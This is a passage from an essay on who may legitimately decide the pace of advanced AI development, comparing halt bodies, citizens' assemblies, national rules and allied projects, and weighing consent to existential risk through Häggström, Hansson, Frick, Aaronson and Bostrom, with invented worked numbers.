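Some invented numbers show why the difference matters. Suppose two hunters each get 4 if both stay to hunt a stag, 3 for leaving to catch a hare, and 0 for waiting alone for the stag. A hunter who thinks the other will stay with probability *c* expects 4*c* from staying and 3 from leaving, and so should stay if *c* is above 75%. The hunters can therefore cooperate without threats if they have good enough evidence about each other. Now suppose a hunter who leaves while the other waits gets 5. Leaving is then better whatever the other does, since 5 is more than 4 and 3 is more than 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and even certainty that the other will stay gives a hunter no reason to stay.

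If the races are stag hunts, the players need assurance rather than coercion. Landemore and Tang say assurance requires verification, so that each side can see what the others are doing, and a witness whom all sides believe. They see the companies' recent promises to let outside evaluators in as a beginning of verification. But evaluators whom a company brings in to apply limits it wrote will not reassure its rivals, let alone a rival government. Landemore and Tang propose a global citizens' assembly as the witness, representative of humanity's diversity and independent of both the companies and national governments.

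Limiting the institution to reporting is an attractive way to avoid the argument about legitimacy. An institution that only reports what it sees has far less power over people than one that can switch off their machines, so by Scherz's reasoning it has to meet a much lower standard. The operator in Osaka would have little reason to question an assembly's right to publish its findings.

Whether assurance would work depends on which game the players are in, and that depends partly on how dangerous they think AI is. A company or country that expects the winner of the race to be ruined along with everyone else has no reason to want a lead. One that puts the danger near zero may see an enormous prize in racing on while the others wait, as in the second version of the stag hunt. Kratsios, who dismissed existential risk as an ideological fixation, would presumably see it that way. One such player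 is enough to make cooperation fail. Assurance is therefore weakest against players who don't fear AI, which is where a halt body is supposed to be strongest.

Tang seems to see some force in this argument. *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (Tang, 2026), posted eight days before the joint essay, argues that with voluntary promises alone, whoever stops first lets an unconstrained rival pull ahead, and that breaking the deadlock takes shared rules. Tang draws a comparison with the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. In Tang's account, investors pushed companies to change their refrigerants only once the treaty had set an end date. The two positions are compatible if the assembly's job is to make shared rules believable. But the Protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, so it did not rely on assurance alone.

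### How soon an assembly could meet

A month earlier, Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* set out how the world's public might deliberate about AI. If there were a few years to spare, she would hold in-person meetings in as many countries as possible, ending in a global assembly. Because there may not be, she proposes three stages, some of which could start sooner than others.

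First, AI models would interview huge numbers of people through services they already use, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, and draft a statement of what people want from AI and what it should never do. This could take months. Next, people would discuss the draft with each other online, with AI facilitators. Finally, there would be local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, and a global assembly that could approve, change or replace the earlier texts.

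Parts of this have precedents. Landemore cites a 2022 forum in which Meta brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries, in small online groups, to discuss bullying in its virtual reality service. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 of its users, in 159 countries and 70 languages, within a week. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes software that summarises discussion well enough for citizens' assemblies to grow from a few hundred members to tens of thousands while people still talk in small groups. These cases make the first two stages look feasible, but none was an attempt to influence a superpower, so they don't show that an assembly could do so.

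The fast version also depends on the companies it is meant to check, because they own the services and their models would summarise the answers. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 leading models with surveys of people in 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's. She would use several models together to record where they disagree, but concedes that a few companies would still control all of them. The independence that a credible witness needs would come only with the slow third stage.

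Her constitution for AI would not be enforceable either. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners have invoked for decades. She admits that many signatories violate it daily. A government that refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or to favourable deals on chips. Norms that gain influence over decades could eventually matter a great deal, but they are a poor substitute for a soft pause that has to start this month.

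Citizens' Track on AI campaigns to put community assemblies and global citizen deliberation at the centre of international AI governance. By September 2026 it had launched a white paper, sent recommendations for the UN's next Global Dialogue on AI Governance and begun designing community assemblies, but its secretariat was still interim. A binding global assembly is not *clearly feasible* in Scherz's sense, although a consultation is.

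The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* raises a different kind of objection. It criticises the attention scholars give to randomly chosen assemblies such as those Landemore favours, and recommends studying enduring democratic publics instead, meaning the lasting groups through which citizens shape what their societies do. An assembly disbands after it reports, so if developers broke a slowdown months later, somebody else would have to notice and penalise them.

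An assembly might be more useful as part of a halt body than as a replacement for one. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an August 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, grants that an emergency may leave little time to deliberate. But an assembly that met beforehand could set limits on what officials may do quickly, and one that met afterwards could review whether they had kept to those limits. Buterin's signers would then have a definition of a warning sign that they had not written, which would answer part of the Kantian complaint about them. However, the assembly would then also face the question of coercion.

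### Rules and projects run by states

A government that wants neither a free race nor a world authority can begin by regulating its own companies, which requires the fewest people to agree. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a plan for American regulation that OpenAI published that year. The plan is much more specific about the parts that can be done quickly, especially overriding state laws with federal law, than about how to measure risk, where to set the thresholds or who would do the assessing. Most of what the system needs to function does not exist yet, and policymakers would have to build much of it, but Congress could start without agreement from other countries.

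In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) went further than the rules he had previously supported. He proposed that independent assessors test models above a certain size, and that the government be able to block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk in any of four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Abroad, he proposed a coalition of democracies that would coordinate their rules, share advanced chips among themselves and keep them from adversaries. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes an alliance that uses supply chains and export controls to wall itself off from autocracies.

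*The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026), a reply written for the Toda Peace Institute, welcomes the domestic half of the proposal but criticises the international half. Ryan argues that an engineered disease would not stop at the coalition's borders, and that members could not verify what was happening in the countries they had shut out, where some of the greatest risks may be. The coalition would also expect cooperation from people who had no part in writing its rules. Ryan objects that Amodei's essay mentions poorer countries only as recipients of benefits, though many of them are among the most exposed because of weak health systems and poor cyber defences.

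Ryan prefers the nuclear precedent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) were designed for rivals as well as friends. He also raises a difficulty he says Amodei overlooked. In 2001, the United States rejected a draft system for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention after a decade of work on it, and the negotiations collapsed. Ryan concludes that because verification is hard, countries should start designing it early. One could as easily conclude that some things are too hard to inspect. Large data centres are easier to find than a small laboratory, which helps Ryan's case for verifying training runs, but not for verifying a finished model that somebody has copied onto ordinary machines.

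Ryan recommends a UN process on verification, a central role for the countries most at risk in setting standards, and learning from arms control between rivals. He also recommends giving a body whose legitimacy extends beyond any one coalition the authority to certify the most dangerous AI and restrict it where necessary. That is close to a halt body, though with much narrower power than Buterin's. So a person who rejects the coalition for Ryan's reasons is led part of the way back to a halt body, which the coalition was supposed to make unnecessary.

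The coalition is closer to feasible, since its likely members already control most of the chip supply. But it needs the United States to share technology with its allies, and the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic, issued the day after Amodei published his essay, is an unpromising start because it cuts off foreign users in general.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, treats such arrangements as successive steps. The first step is national rules for the largest training runs. An international agency would then check each country's rules, and under an agreement on chips, countries without approved rules could not obtain the most advanced ones. Belfield also considers chips that start a large training run only when several parties have approved it with cryptographic signatures. This resembles the soft pause, but each veto applies to only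 one training run and leaves hospitals' machines running.

The last step would be a single project to build advanced AI, shared by the United States, its democratic allies and the leading Western companies. Belfield ranks it against a private project and a purely national one on seven criteria, from 1 (best) to 3 (worst).

| | US-led allied | National | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 1 | 2 | 3 |
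| Safe | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Secure against theft | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Peaceful | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Non-adversarial | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Not prone to misuse | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Feasible | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The reasoning is mostly about incentives. Competition and limited cash push companies to race, and they don't bear all the damage from accidents. A national project could impose the strictest security, but it would concentrate power in one government and might frighten other countries into racing or worse. Several democracies working together would have more people able to object to misuse, and could more easily convince outsiders that they meant no harm.

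Ranks don't show how far apart the projects are, so the column totals, 10 for the allied project and 16 for each of the others, can mislead. If the allied project is only a little safer and a hundred times less likely to happen, its first places matter very little. "Non-adversarial" and "peaceful" also overlap, so a project that reassures its rivals gets credit twice for much the same quality. Belfield uses "legitimate" to mean that people can and do accept the process as fair and that its benefits spread widely. That is partly legitimacy belief and partly good results, so ranking first on it does not show that the allies would have a right to rule anyone.

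Belfield's closest model for the bottom row is the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with allies and private contractors at an initial cost of about $400 billion, and which is notorious for delays and overspending. Allies have some bargaining power, because the machines that make advanced chips come from the Netherlands and the best factories are in Taiwan, but several allies depend on America for their defence. Belfield expects these institutions to take years or decades. He calls a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable, because the technology is so important to security and so likely to be stolen.

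All three columns also describe ways of building advanced AI. Someone who thinks nobody should build it yet will not prefer any of them to the others. For that person, the relevant alternatives to a halt body are the earlier steps (national rules and the chip agreement), which could slow a dangerous project instead of merging it with others.

### A worked example with invented numbers

A small calculation shows how a third arrangement can change the result. Every number in it is invented. Let *p* be the chance of an AI catastrophe if developers decide alone, and let the catastrophe count as a loss of 100. The expected costs are:

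- developers alone: 100*p*;
- halt body: 40*p* + 3;
- third arrangement, perhaps national rules with shared inspections: 50*p* + 0.9.

The halt body removes 60% of the danger, and the third arrangement removes half of it. The 3 and the 0.9 stand for the harm each would do through abuse of its power and delays to useful AI, whether or not a catastrophe was coming.

The halt body beats the developers when 40*p* + 3 < 100*p*, which means *p* must be above 5%. The third arrangement beats the developers when 50*p* + 0.9 < 100*p*, so *p* must be above 1.8%. The halt body beats the third arrangement when 40*p* + 3 < 50*p* + 0.9, which requires *p* to be above 21%.

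| Chance of catastrophe (*p*) | Developers | Halt body | Third arrangement | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 | 3.4 | 1.4 | Developers |
| 3% | 3.0 | 4.2 | 2.4 | Third arrangement |
| 10% | 10.0 | 7.0 | 5.9 | Third arrangement |
| 25% | 25.0 | 13.0 | 13.4 | Halt body |

Developers are best below 1.8%, the third arrangement between 1.8% and 21%, and the halt body above that. Between 5% and 21%, the halt body does better than the developers but worse than the third arrangement, so an advocate who compares it only with the developers could recommend the wrong institution. Amodei's old estimate of 10 to 25% includes values on both sides of 21%, so two people who both accept it could reasonably prefer different institutions.

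An attempt to set up either institution might fail and leave the developers in charge, so the comparison can also include each one's chance of success. At a *p* of 10%, the halt body would save 3 (10 minus 7) if established, and the third arrangement would save 4.1. If their chances of being established are 20% and 60%, the attempts would save an expected 0.6 and about 2.5. Even at a *p* of 25%, where the halt body would save 12 and the third arrangement 11.6, a third arrangement that was only slightly more likely to be established would be the better one to attempt. Losses from switching favour whichever institution already exists. With a halt body already running and *p* at 10%, switching to the third arrangement would save 1.1, so it would not be worthwhile if the transition itself lost 2.

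The boundaries move a lot with small changes in the assumed figures. If the harm from abuse and delay under the halt body were 4 rather than 3, the 21% would rise to 31%. If instead the body left 30% of the danger rather than 40%, the 21% would fall to 10.5%. Nobody knows these figures nearly that accurately. The 3 is especially doubtful because it represents abuse as a steady harm, when abuse might be a small chance of something nearly as bad as the catastrophe.

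Such sums also leave out most of what the philosophers were arguing about. They add together a death from a reckless training run and a death from a delayed medicine, though one may be a wrong that somebody did and the other a misfortune. They leave out who bears the burden, so a halt that fell entirely on countries without any AI companies would count the same as one that fell on the companies. Having the lowest number in a row of the table doesn't give anyone a right to be obeyed. The table also can't be used without a value for *p*. The developers use their own estimate when they decide whether to train the next model, and a halt body would use its own when it decided whether to stop them. The calculation doesn't settle whose estimate should count.

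## Whether people have agreed to the risk, and whom they would let decide

Even if developers and their critics agreed on the chance of a catastrophe, the people who might die in it could complain that nobody had asked them. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, starts with a taxi ride. You are riding with your two closest relatives when the driver reaches a canal bridge that has begun to lift for a ship. He asks whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. You say no, and he waits.

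In August 2025, just before OpenAI released GPT-5, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compared the driver with Sam Altman. He thinks Altman had the stronger duty to hold back, for three reasons. The passengers know the odds, whereas nobody has a reliable estimate of the danger from a new model. Far more is at stake with a new model, and the driver, unlike Altman, asks the people he would put at risk. The second reason is the least convincing, because a new model also offers far more than five minutes.

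The world's survival after OpenAI released GPT-5 does not show that the release was right. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, imagines an engineer who decides not to reinforce a bridge before a single heavy transport, although there is a 50% chance that the bridge will collapse. It holds, but most of us would still say she decided badly. Häggström's historical example is the first nuclear test, in 1945. Physicists had studied whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and thought it very unlikely, though they wanted more work on the question. The people who went ahead with the test did not know, as we do now, that this was impossible.

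### A veto for everyone

A patient who understands an operation can refuse it, even if everyone else on the ward thinks she should have it. Häggström finds it plausible at first glance that a developer needs the same informed consent before risking someone's life, but he accepts a dilemma from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. If every affected person has a veto, nobody can carry out a project that affects many people, because someone will always object. If people have no veto, they cannot opt out, and Hansson thinks it is wrong to call what they give "informed consent".

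Giving everyone a veto over risks imposed on them could block even ordinary activities. In Hansson's examples, you could forbid me to drive in your town, and I could forbid you to heat your house with coal, because the smoke slightly raises my risk of disease. He calls the result "a society of stalemates". Universal vetoes would not favour a halt to AI either. A soft pause carries risks too, such as delayed medicines, so one person could veto the pause while another vetoed the next training run.

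Some philosophers look instead to what people would agree to under fair conditions. Hansson objects that people have different attitudes to risk, so they wouldn't all bring the same rule to the discussion. A cautious person might choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, while a bolder person might choose the one with the best average outcome. If we stipulate that everyone uses the same rule, that rule determines the answer and their agreement adds nothing.

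Even willing citizens could not learn how large the risk is, because the developers do not know. Häggström points out that OpenAI wrote in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, but called for more research to characterise such risks fully. Consent may still be possible, since volunteers in the first trial of a drug also accept dangers that nobody has measured, provided the doctors admit this. The heads of the AI companies have publicly admitted a good deal about the risk, but they have not asked anyone to consent to it.

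Häggström says developers need democratically legitimate consent from the population as a whole before going ahead, partly because AI would transform work and society even if it killed nobody. Such consent would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters knew enough to judge it. In a 2026 post, *Full speed ahead!*, he suggests that building superintelligence should require at least the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

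This would be a demanding test, but passing it would not amount to informed consent. If two of the three passengers vote to jump the bridge, the third can reasonably say that her relatives have no business risking her life to save five minutes. Yet majorities do make decisions that lead to deaths. A legislature that raises a speed limit knows that somebody will probably die as a result, and most people think it is entitled to do so. In that case, the risk to each person is small, and whoever loses the vote can campaign to reverse it, which nobody could do after an extinction.

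Another possibility is to give people a say in proportion to what they stand to lose. For extinction, this is close to one person, one vote, since everyone's life is at stake. A halt affects people much less equally. A patient whose hospital uses AI to read scans has more to lose from a soft pause than someone who rarely uses a computer, so such patients might deserve more say over the pause than over the next release.

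Nobody can hold a world vote at present, so it matters a great deal what developers may do in the meantime, and the idea of consent does not settle that. Häggström would have them wait until they have consent, while someone who shares Thierer's presumption in favour of innovation would let them carry on until a majority objected.

### The strongest complaint

Contractualists try to respect each person without giving everyone a veto. They hold, roughly, that an action is permissible if it follows a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. A person cannot reasonably reject a principle just because it burdens them. Their complaint has to be at least as strong as the complaints other people would have about the alternatives. Contractualists compare these complaints one person at a time, so on their view a million mild headaches do not add up to something worse than a death.

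Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, developed one way to apply this to risky choices. It is called ex ante contractualism because it looks at each person's prospects before anyone knows how things will turn out. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* defines it as the view that we should follow principles that satisfy the strongest individual claim, where a person's claim depends on the expected value of a policy for them.

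Philosophers test the view with a vaccine example. *Intertwined Fates and Why Ex-Ante Contractualism Cannot Handle Them* (2026) describes a population in which everyone will catch a disease and lose a finger unless they receive a vaccine that has a small chance of killing them. If that chance is one in a million and ten million people are vaccinated, about ten will die. But each person, asked beforehand, would rather take the tiny risk than certainly lose a finger, so nobody has a good complaint against vaccinating. This seems right, and it is an improvement on the veto.

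In a second version of the case, the vaccine kills the ten people who have a certain gene and saves everyone else, but nobody knows who the ten are. Each person's prospects are the same as before, so Frick's view again permits vaccination. It would forbid vaccination if doctors knew who the ten were. Many philosophers find it hard to believe that ten certain deaths become acceptable because nobody knows who will die. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* concludes that contractualists should adopt an ex post approach, which judges complaints by how people actually end up.

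The gene problem does not arise if AI kills everyone, because nobody is singled out. Frick's view then permits the risk, regardless of how many people would die, as long as taking it is in each person's interest beforehand.

Moving to an ex post approach may not help much. One version discounts a complaint only by the chance that somebody will end up with it. The vaccine will almost certainly kill somebody, so that person's complaint keeps nearly its full weight. A one-in-a-million risk of extinction has only a one-in-a-million chance of killing anybody, so the complaint against it has almost no weight. A contractualist who reasons this way would find the extinction risk easier to justify than the vaccine, even though the vaccine kills about ten people and the extinction risk, as Häggström calculates, kills 8,000 on average (eight billion people multiplied by one in a million).

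That seems the wrong way round. Häggström is himself wary of multiplying very small probabilities by very large losses, and he does not treat the 8,000 as enough to prohibit the risk. But a theory that compares complaints one at a time is a poor guide to extinction on its own, because it cannot account for the fact that everyone would die together.

Hansson's *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) also proposes that everyone has a presumptive right not to have risks imposed on them. Others may override this right if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Road traffic might qualify, since most people both endanger others and gain from being able to travel. AI development does not look much like this at present. The farmer may get cheaper medicine or better forecasts, but he exposes the developers to no comparable risk,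 and they decide the terms and collect most of the money. Hansson's condition would also apply to a halt, which gives hospitals another claim to compensation besides Nozick's.

### Aaronson's 2%

If people have no veto, someone has to decide how much risk is too much. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, defined a person's "Faust parameter" in *Should GPT exist?* (February 2023). It is the highest probability of an existential catastrophe that the person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He admitted that his own might be as high as 2%.

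Some readers took this for his estimate of the danger. In a second post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he pointed out that he had only said what risk he would tolerate. He then estimated a chance, also about 2%, that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought it at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and favoured proceeding with extreme caution.

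Häggström treats the parameter as a threshold for AI development in general, so that Aaronson would not consider a risk below 2% a good enough reason to stop. But the original question described a single bargain, which offered far more than any one release has delivered.

Whether a risk is acceptable depends on the benefit sought as well as the probability of harm. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, argues that it is especially wrong to expose people to a risk of great harm, without their consent, for somebody else's pure benefit, meaning a benefit that does not reduce anything bad. We may slightly endanger pedestrians by driving a little too fast to get a badly injured person to hospital, but not to make somebody's pleasure more intense. Knutsson is mainly concerned with extreme suffering, but the distinction seems to apply to death too. Learning what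 preceded the Big Bang is close to a pure benefit, and so a weak reason to endanger people who would rather live without knowing. A cure for cancer is more like the drive to the hospital, because it would reduce something bad.

Häggström warns against applying a figure like 2% to each new model. If Altman thought the risk acceptable for GPT-5, he would presumably think so again for GPT-6, and his rivals would reason the same way about their own models. If each release carries an independent 2% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* releases is 1 − 0.98^*n*.

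| Releases | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 20 | 33% |
| 35 | 51% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 100 | 87% |

The total risk passes one half at the 35th release. Five companies with seven releases each would reach that point even if none of them exceeded its own limit. To keep the total at 2% over 35 releases, each release would have to carry a risk of less than about 0.06%, or one in 1,700.

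The formula treats each release as an independent risk. That probably overstates the danger of a model that differs only slightly from one people have used safely for months. At the other extreme, the risk of every release might depend on the same unknown fact, such as whether current training methods give models dangerous goals. If there is a 2% chance that they do, the total risk is 2% after one release and still 2% after 35. The actual risk is presumably somewhere between these extremes. Past releases are also less reassuring if the danger appears only above some level of ability that no model has yet reached.

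This counts against letting each developer set a risk limit for its own models, because nobody is then responsible for the total. A halt body could track the total for the whole world, and an ordinary regulator could track it within one country. But either would fail to limit the total, as the companies would, if it approved each new model because a 2% risk seemed small.

A Faust parameter is also personal. Aaronson can accept a 2% risk to himself, as he might accept the risk of climbing a mountain, but that doesn't mean the farmer has accepted it. Häggström declines to give his own figure, but says it is far below the present danger, which he puts well into double-digit percentages. He also says developers should have to show that a model's risk is small before they deploy it.

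### People who never agreed to a halt

In *Should GPT exist?*, Aaronson responds to people who ask who gave OpenAI and Google the right to release language models on an unsuspecting world. He says one could ask the same about whoever introduced the printing press, electric power and cars, and he asks in turn by what right anyone would now take AI away. His example is the campaigners of the 1970s and 1980s who were sure they were saving the world from nuclear power and who, in his view, left it more dependent on fossil fuels.

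To put his question in terms of the taxi, suppose one passenger is having a heart attack and the hospital is across the canal. The others can no longer refuse the jump and wait without endangering her. Whatever the driver does, he will risk the life of somebody who has not agreed to it.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, in effect puts everybody in that passenger's position. His earlier work did much to make people worry about extinction from AI. He now argues that developing superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette. The condition is ageing and disease, and he notes that 170,000 people die every day of these and other causes.

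He first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that if the launch goes well, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching lengthens the average remaining life if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, that is, if *x* is below about 97%.

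The 97% limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, and the limit would fall to 33%. Bostrom also considers life afterwards being better as well as longer, which raises the limit. If life were twice as good, the 33% would become 67%.

A more realistic choice is when to launch, since waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40) and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). Let *p*₀ be the risk of killing everyone if the launch happened today, and *r* the rate at which safety work shrinks that risk. After a wait of *t* years, the average person can expect this many more years of life in total:

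E(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)) / *m*₁

The first term is the years people can expect to live during the wait. The second multiplies the chance of surviving the wait by the chance that the launch goes well and by the 1,400 years. The best waiting time is:

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If this is zero or negative, the best time is now. The table lists some of the waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

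| Share of the risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

An early launch is often best when safety progress is very slow, because waiting achieves so little, and when it is very fast, because the work is soon done. At the best moment to launch, the remaining risk is (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*). If safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, the waits of 9.4 and 13.8 years in the table still end in a launch with a nearly 19% chance of killing everyone.

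In one of Bostrom's many variations, people care 3% less about each further year into the future. With a starting risk of 50% and 1% yearly progress, the best plan then changes from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. He also expects safety work to go fastest just after the technology exists, when researchers can study the real system. In many of those cases, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. A well-timed soft pause would fit this advice, though he adds that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

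Under his simplest assumptions, we can also calculate how much a soft pause must reduce the risk to lengthen the average life. Suppose superintelligence is ready and a pause delays its launch by a year. With an annual death rate of 1/40, about 2.5% of people die while they wait. If the launch risk is 20%, the pause must bring it down to about 18% or lower. If the risk is 2%, the pause shortens the average life even if it removes the risk entirely.

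But 2.5% is too high a death rate for a single year. The simple model spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most deaths come in old age. By Bostrom's own figure, about 62 million people die each year, which is 0.8% of eight billion. The lower rate makes the soft pause much easier to justify, since it would be worthwhile if it cut a 20% risk to about 19.4%, or a 2% risk to about 1.3%.

The averages also combine people whose interests conflict. Bostrom acknowledges that people who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch than people who are young and comfortable. He argues that giving extra weight to the worse off would usually favour launching sooner.

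Suppose a child has 70 years left to live, a woman of 80 has 8, and superintelligence would give each of them 20 more. At a launch risk of 25%, the child's expected remaining life falls from 70 years to 67.5, while the woman's rises from 8 to 21. If we measure claims in expected years, her claim is much stronger, so Frick's test permits the launch even though it makes the child worse off. At a risk of 40%, the child would lose 16 years and the woman would gain about 9, so his claim is stronger and the test forbids the launch. A stricter principle that permitted a risk only if nobody could expect to lose by it would forbid both launches.

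In his reply, *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström angrily objects that Bostrom considers only people alive today, though much of Bostrom's earlier work was about future generations, and that the calculation leaves out most of what people care about besides their own well-being. Bostrom says he is leaving future generations for later work. He also grants that an old person may prefer a later launch for a grandchild's sake, but expects such concerns to roughly cancel out, because the young care about the old too.

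Häggström's best objection is that Bostrom says nothing about consent. In the surgery comparison, a patient may refuse a bypass operation that would probably lengthen her life, and the surgeon may not operate on everyone in the building just because the average patient would benefit. Häggström guesses that most ordinary people would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. That seems plausible for people in good health, but perhaps less so for the dying.

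Consent does not justify the halt body, because the woman of 80 has not agreed to a pause either. Its staff also cannot claim that they are merely declining to intervene. They are like a man who blocks an ambulance because he thinks its brakes are faulty. He is preventing a rescue, so he needs good reason to doubt the brakes. In the body's defence, the rescue in Bostrom's argument is speculative, because it relies on cures that nobody has found yet.

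Advocates of a halt often reply that a halt, unlike extinction, can be ended. Death during the pause is still final for the person who dies, but the survivors can re-examine the evidence and lift the halt. If people launch the AI too early, there may be nobody left to learn from the mistake. Extinction would also destroy what people hope will outlive them, such as their families and their life's work, and prevent all later generations from existing. Häggström cites Bostrom's own conservative estimate of 10^16 future people, which makes a one-in-a-million risk of extinction equivalent to an expected loss of ten billion lives. Häggström now considers such calculations an impractical detour when people alive today are in danger.

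I find nothing in Bostrom's calculation that defeats this reply, provided the halt really does end.

It is a reason to err on the side of waiting when the danger is serious and the delay is short, but it does not provide the missing consent. The woman of 80 can accept that humanity would recover from a pause and still point out that she would not.

### What opinion polls can add

If neither side can get everyone's agreement, what most people want still seems relevant. Häggström says polls suggest that a silent majority, at least in the West, wants to slow the race to superintelligence. He cites press reports on American opinion from 2023 and British opinion from 2025. Together with the YouGov poll on a global watchdog, these reports make it hard to claim that the public has welcomed what developers are doing.

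They fall well short of his own standard. The United States and Britain have about a twentieth of the world's people, and a majority there is weak evidence of what people in India or Nigeria would accept. People in poorer countries might be more worried, because they have less protection if something goes wrong, or more impatient for AI, because they have more to gain from cheap medical advice.

Even a worldwide poll would not be consent. A person consents to a particular proposal, and that consent changes what others may do to them. Someone who answers a poll usually knows that nothing will follow from the answer.

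The wording of poll questions also matters a great deal. Someone who agrees that AI companies should slow down might be appalled by a plan to switch off 99% of the world's computing power, or might distrust the United Nations even more than the companies. An advocate of a halt body therefore cannot treat every complaint about developers as support for that body. To learn whom people would let decide, a pollster would have to name the candidates, describe what each could do, and explain how a halt would affect ordinary users.

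Researchers can go further with a survey experiment, in which they give randomly chosen groups different descriptions of an institution and compare the answers. One description might say that the body consults the public before it acts, and another that it has prevented several accidents. If the first raised people's confidence more, that would suggest they care about procedure. If the second did, that would suggest they care about performance. The distinction matters because the comparative argument concerns only performance. A body could perform much better than the developers and still lack public support if people mainly wanted a say in its decisions.

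To test the comparative argument, the researchers would also have to vary the baseline. Half the respondents would read only about the halt body, while the other half would first read that, without it, a few private companies would decide how fast to develop AI. If the second group were more willing to accept the body's orders, the comparison would have increased belief in the body's legitimacy. But people can be wrong about who has a right to rule them. Their answers might also change if they read about national laws instead of private companies, or learned that the body could switch off the machines in their own hospital.

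## How far developers answer to anyone

By late 2026, California, New York and the EU had passed laws on the most capable AI models, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and six companies had signed a safety commitment with President Trump. A survey respondent who read only that a few private companies decide how fast to develop AI would therefore get an incomplete picture.

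The developers don't claim to be under firm control, though. Amodei had already said that nobody elected him. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, went further in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), writing that the leading developers "largely set their own rules" for managing the most serious risks. To judge whether they answer to anyone else, we have to ask of each check who wrote the standard, who finds out whether the developer met it, and who can penalize the developer if it did not.

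### Boards, trusts and house rules

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities, High and Critical. The company promises not to release a model that reaches High until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development. A Safety Advisory Group of the company's own leaders recommends which safeguards to use. OpenAI's leadership may approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

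In August 2026 OpenAI decided that its next model, Astra, might warrant a rating of Critical for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that rating. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI could have avoided expense and delay by rating the model lower, so the rating is some evidence that a company's own rules can restrain it. But OpenAI had written the threshold and judged the results itself, and it had released Astra by 11 September.

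The safety committee has had some outside backing since October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept the right to appoint and remove those directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose the change after OpenAI accepted conditions. One was that the safety committee would belong to the Foundation and could stop a release even when the company's thresholds allowed it. If OpenAI broke the conditions, the two attorneys general, who are both elected, would have grounds to act.

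That is more than most companies have, but day to day the committee's members answer to a board that chooses its own successors. A board's formal power can also fail when the board tries to use it. In November 2023, before the restructuring, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman. He was back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave.

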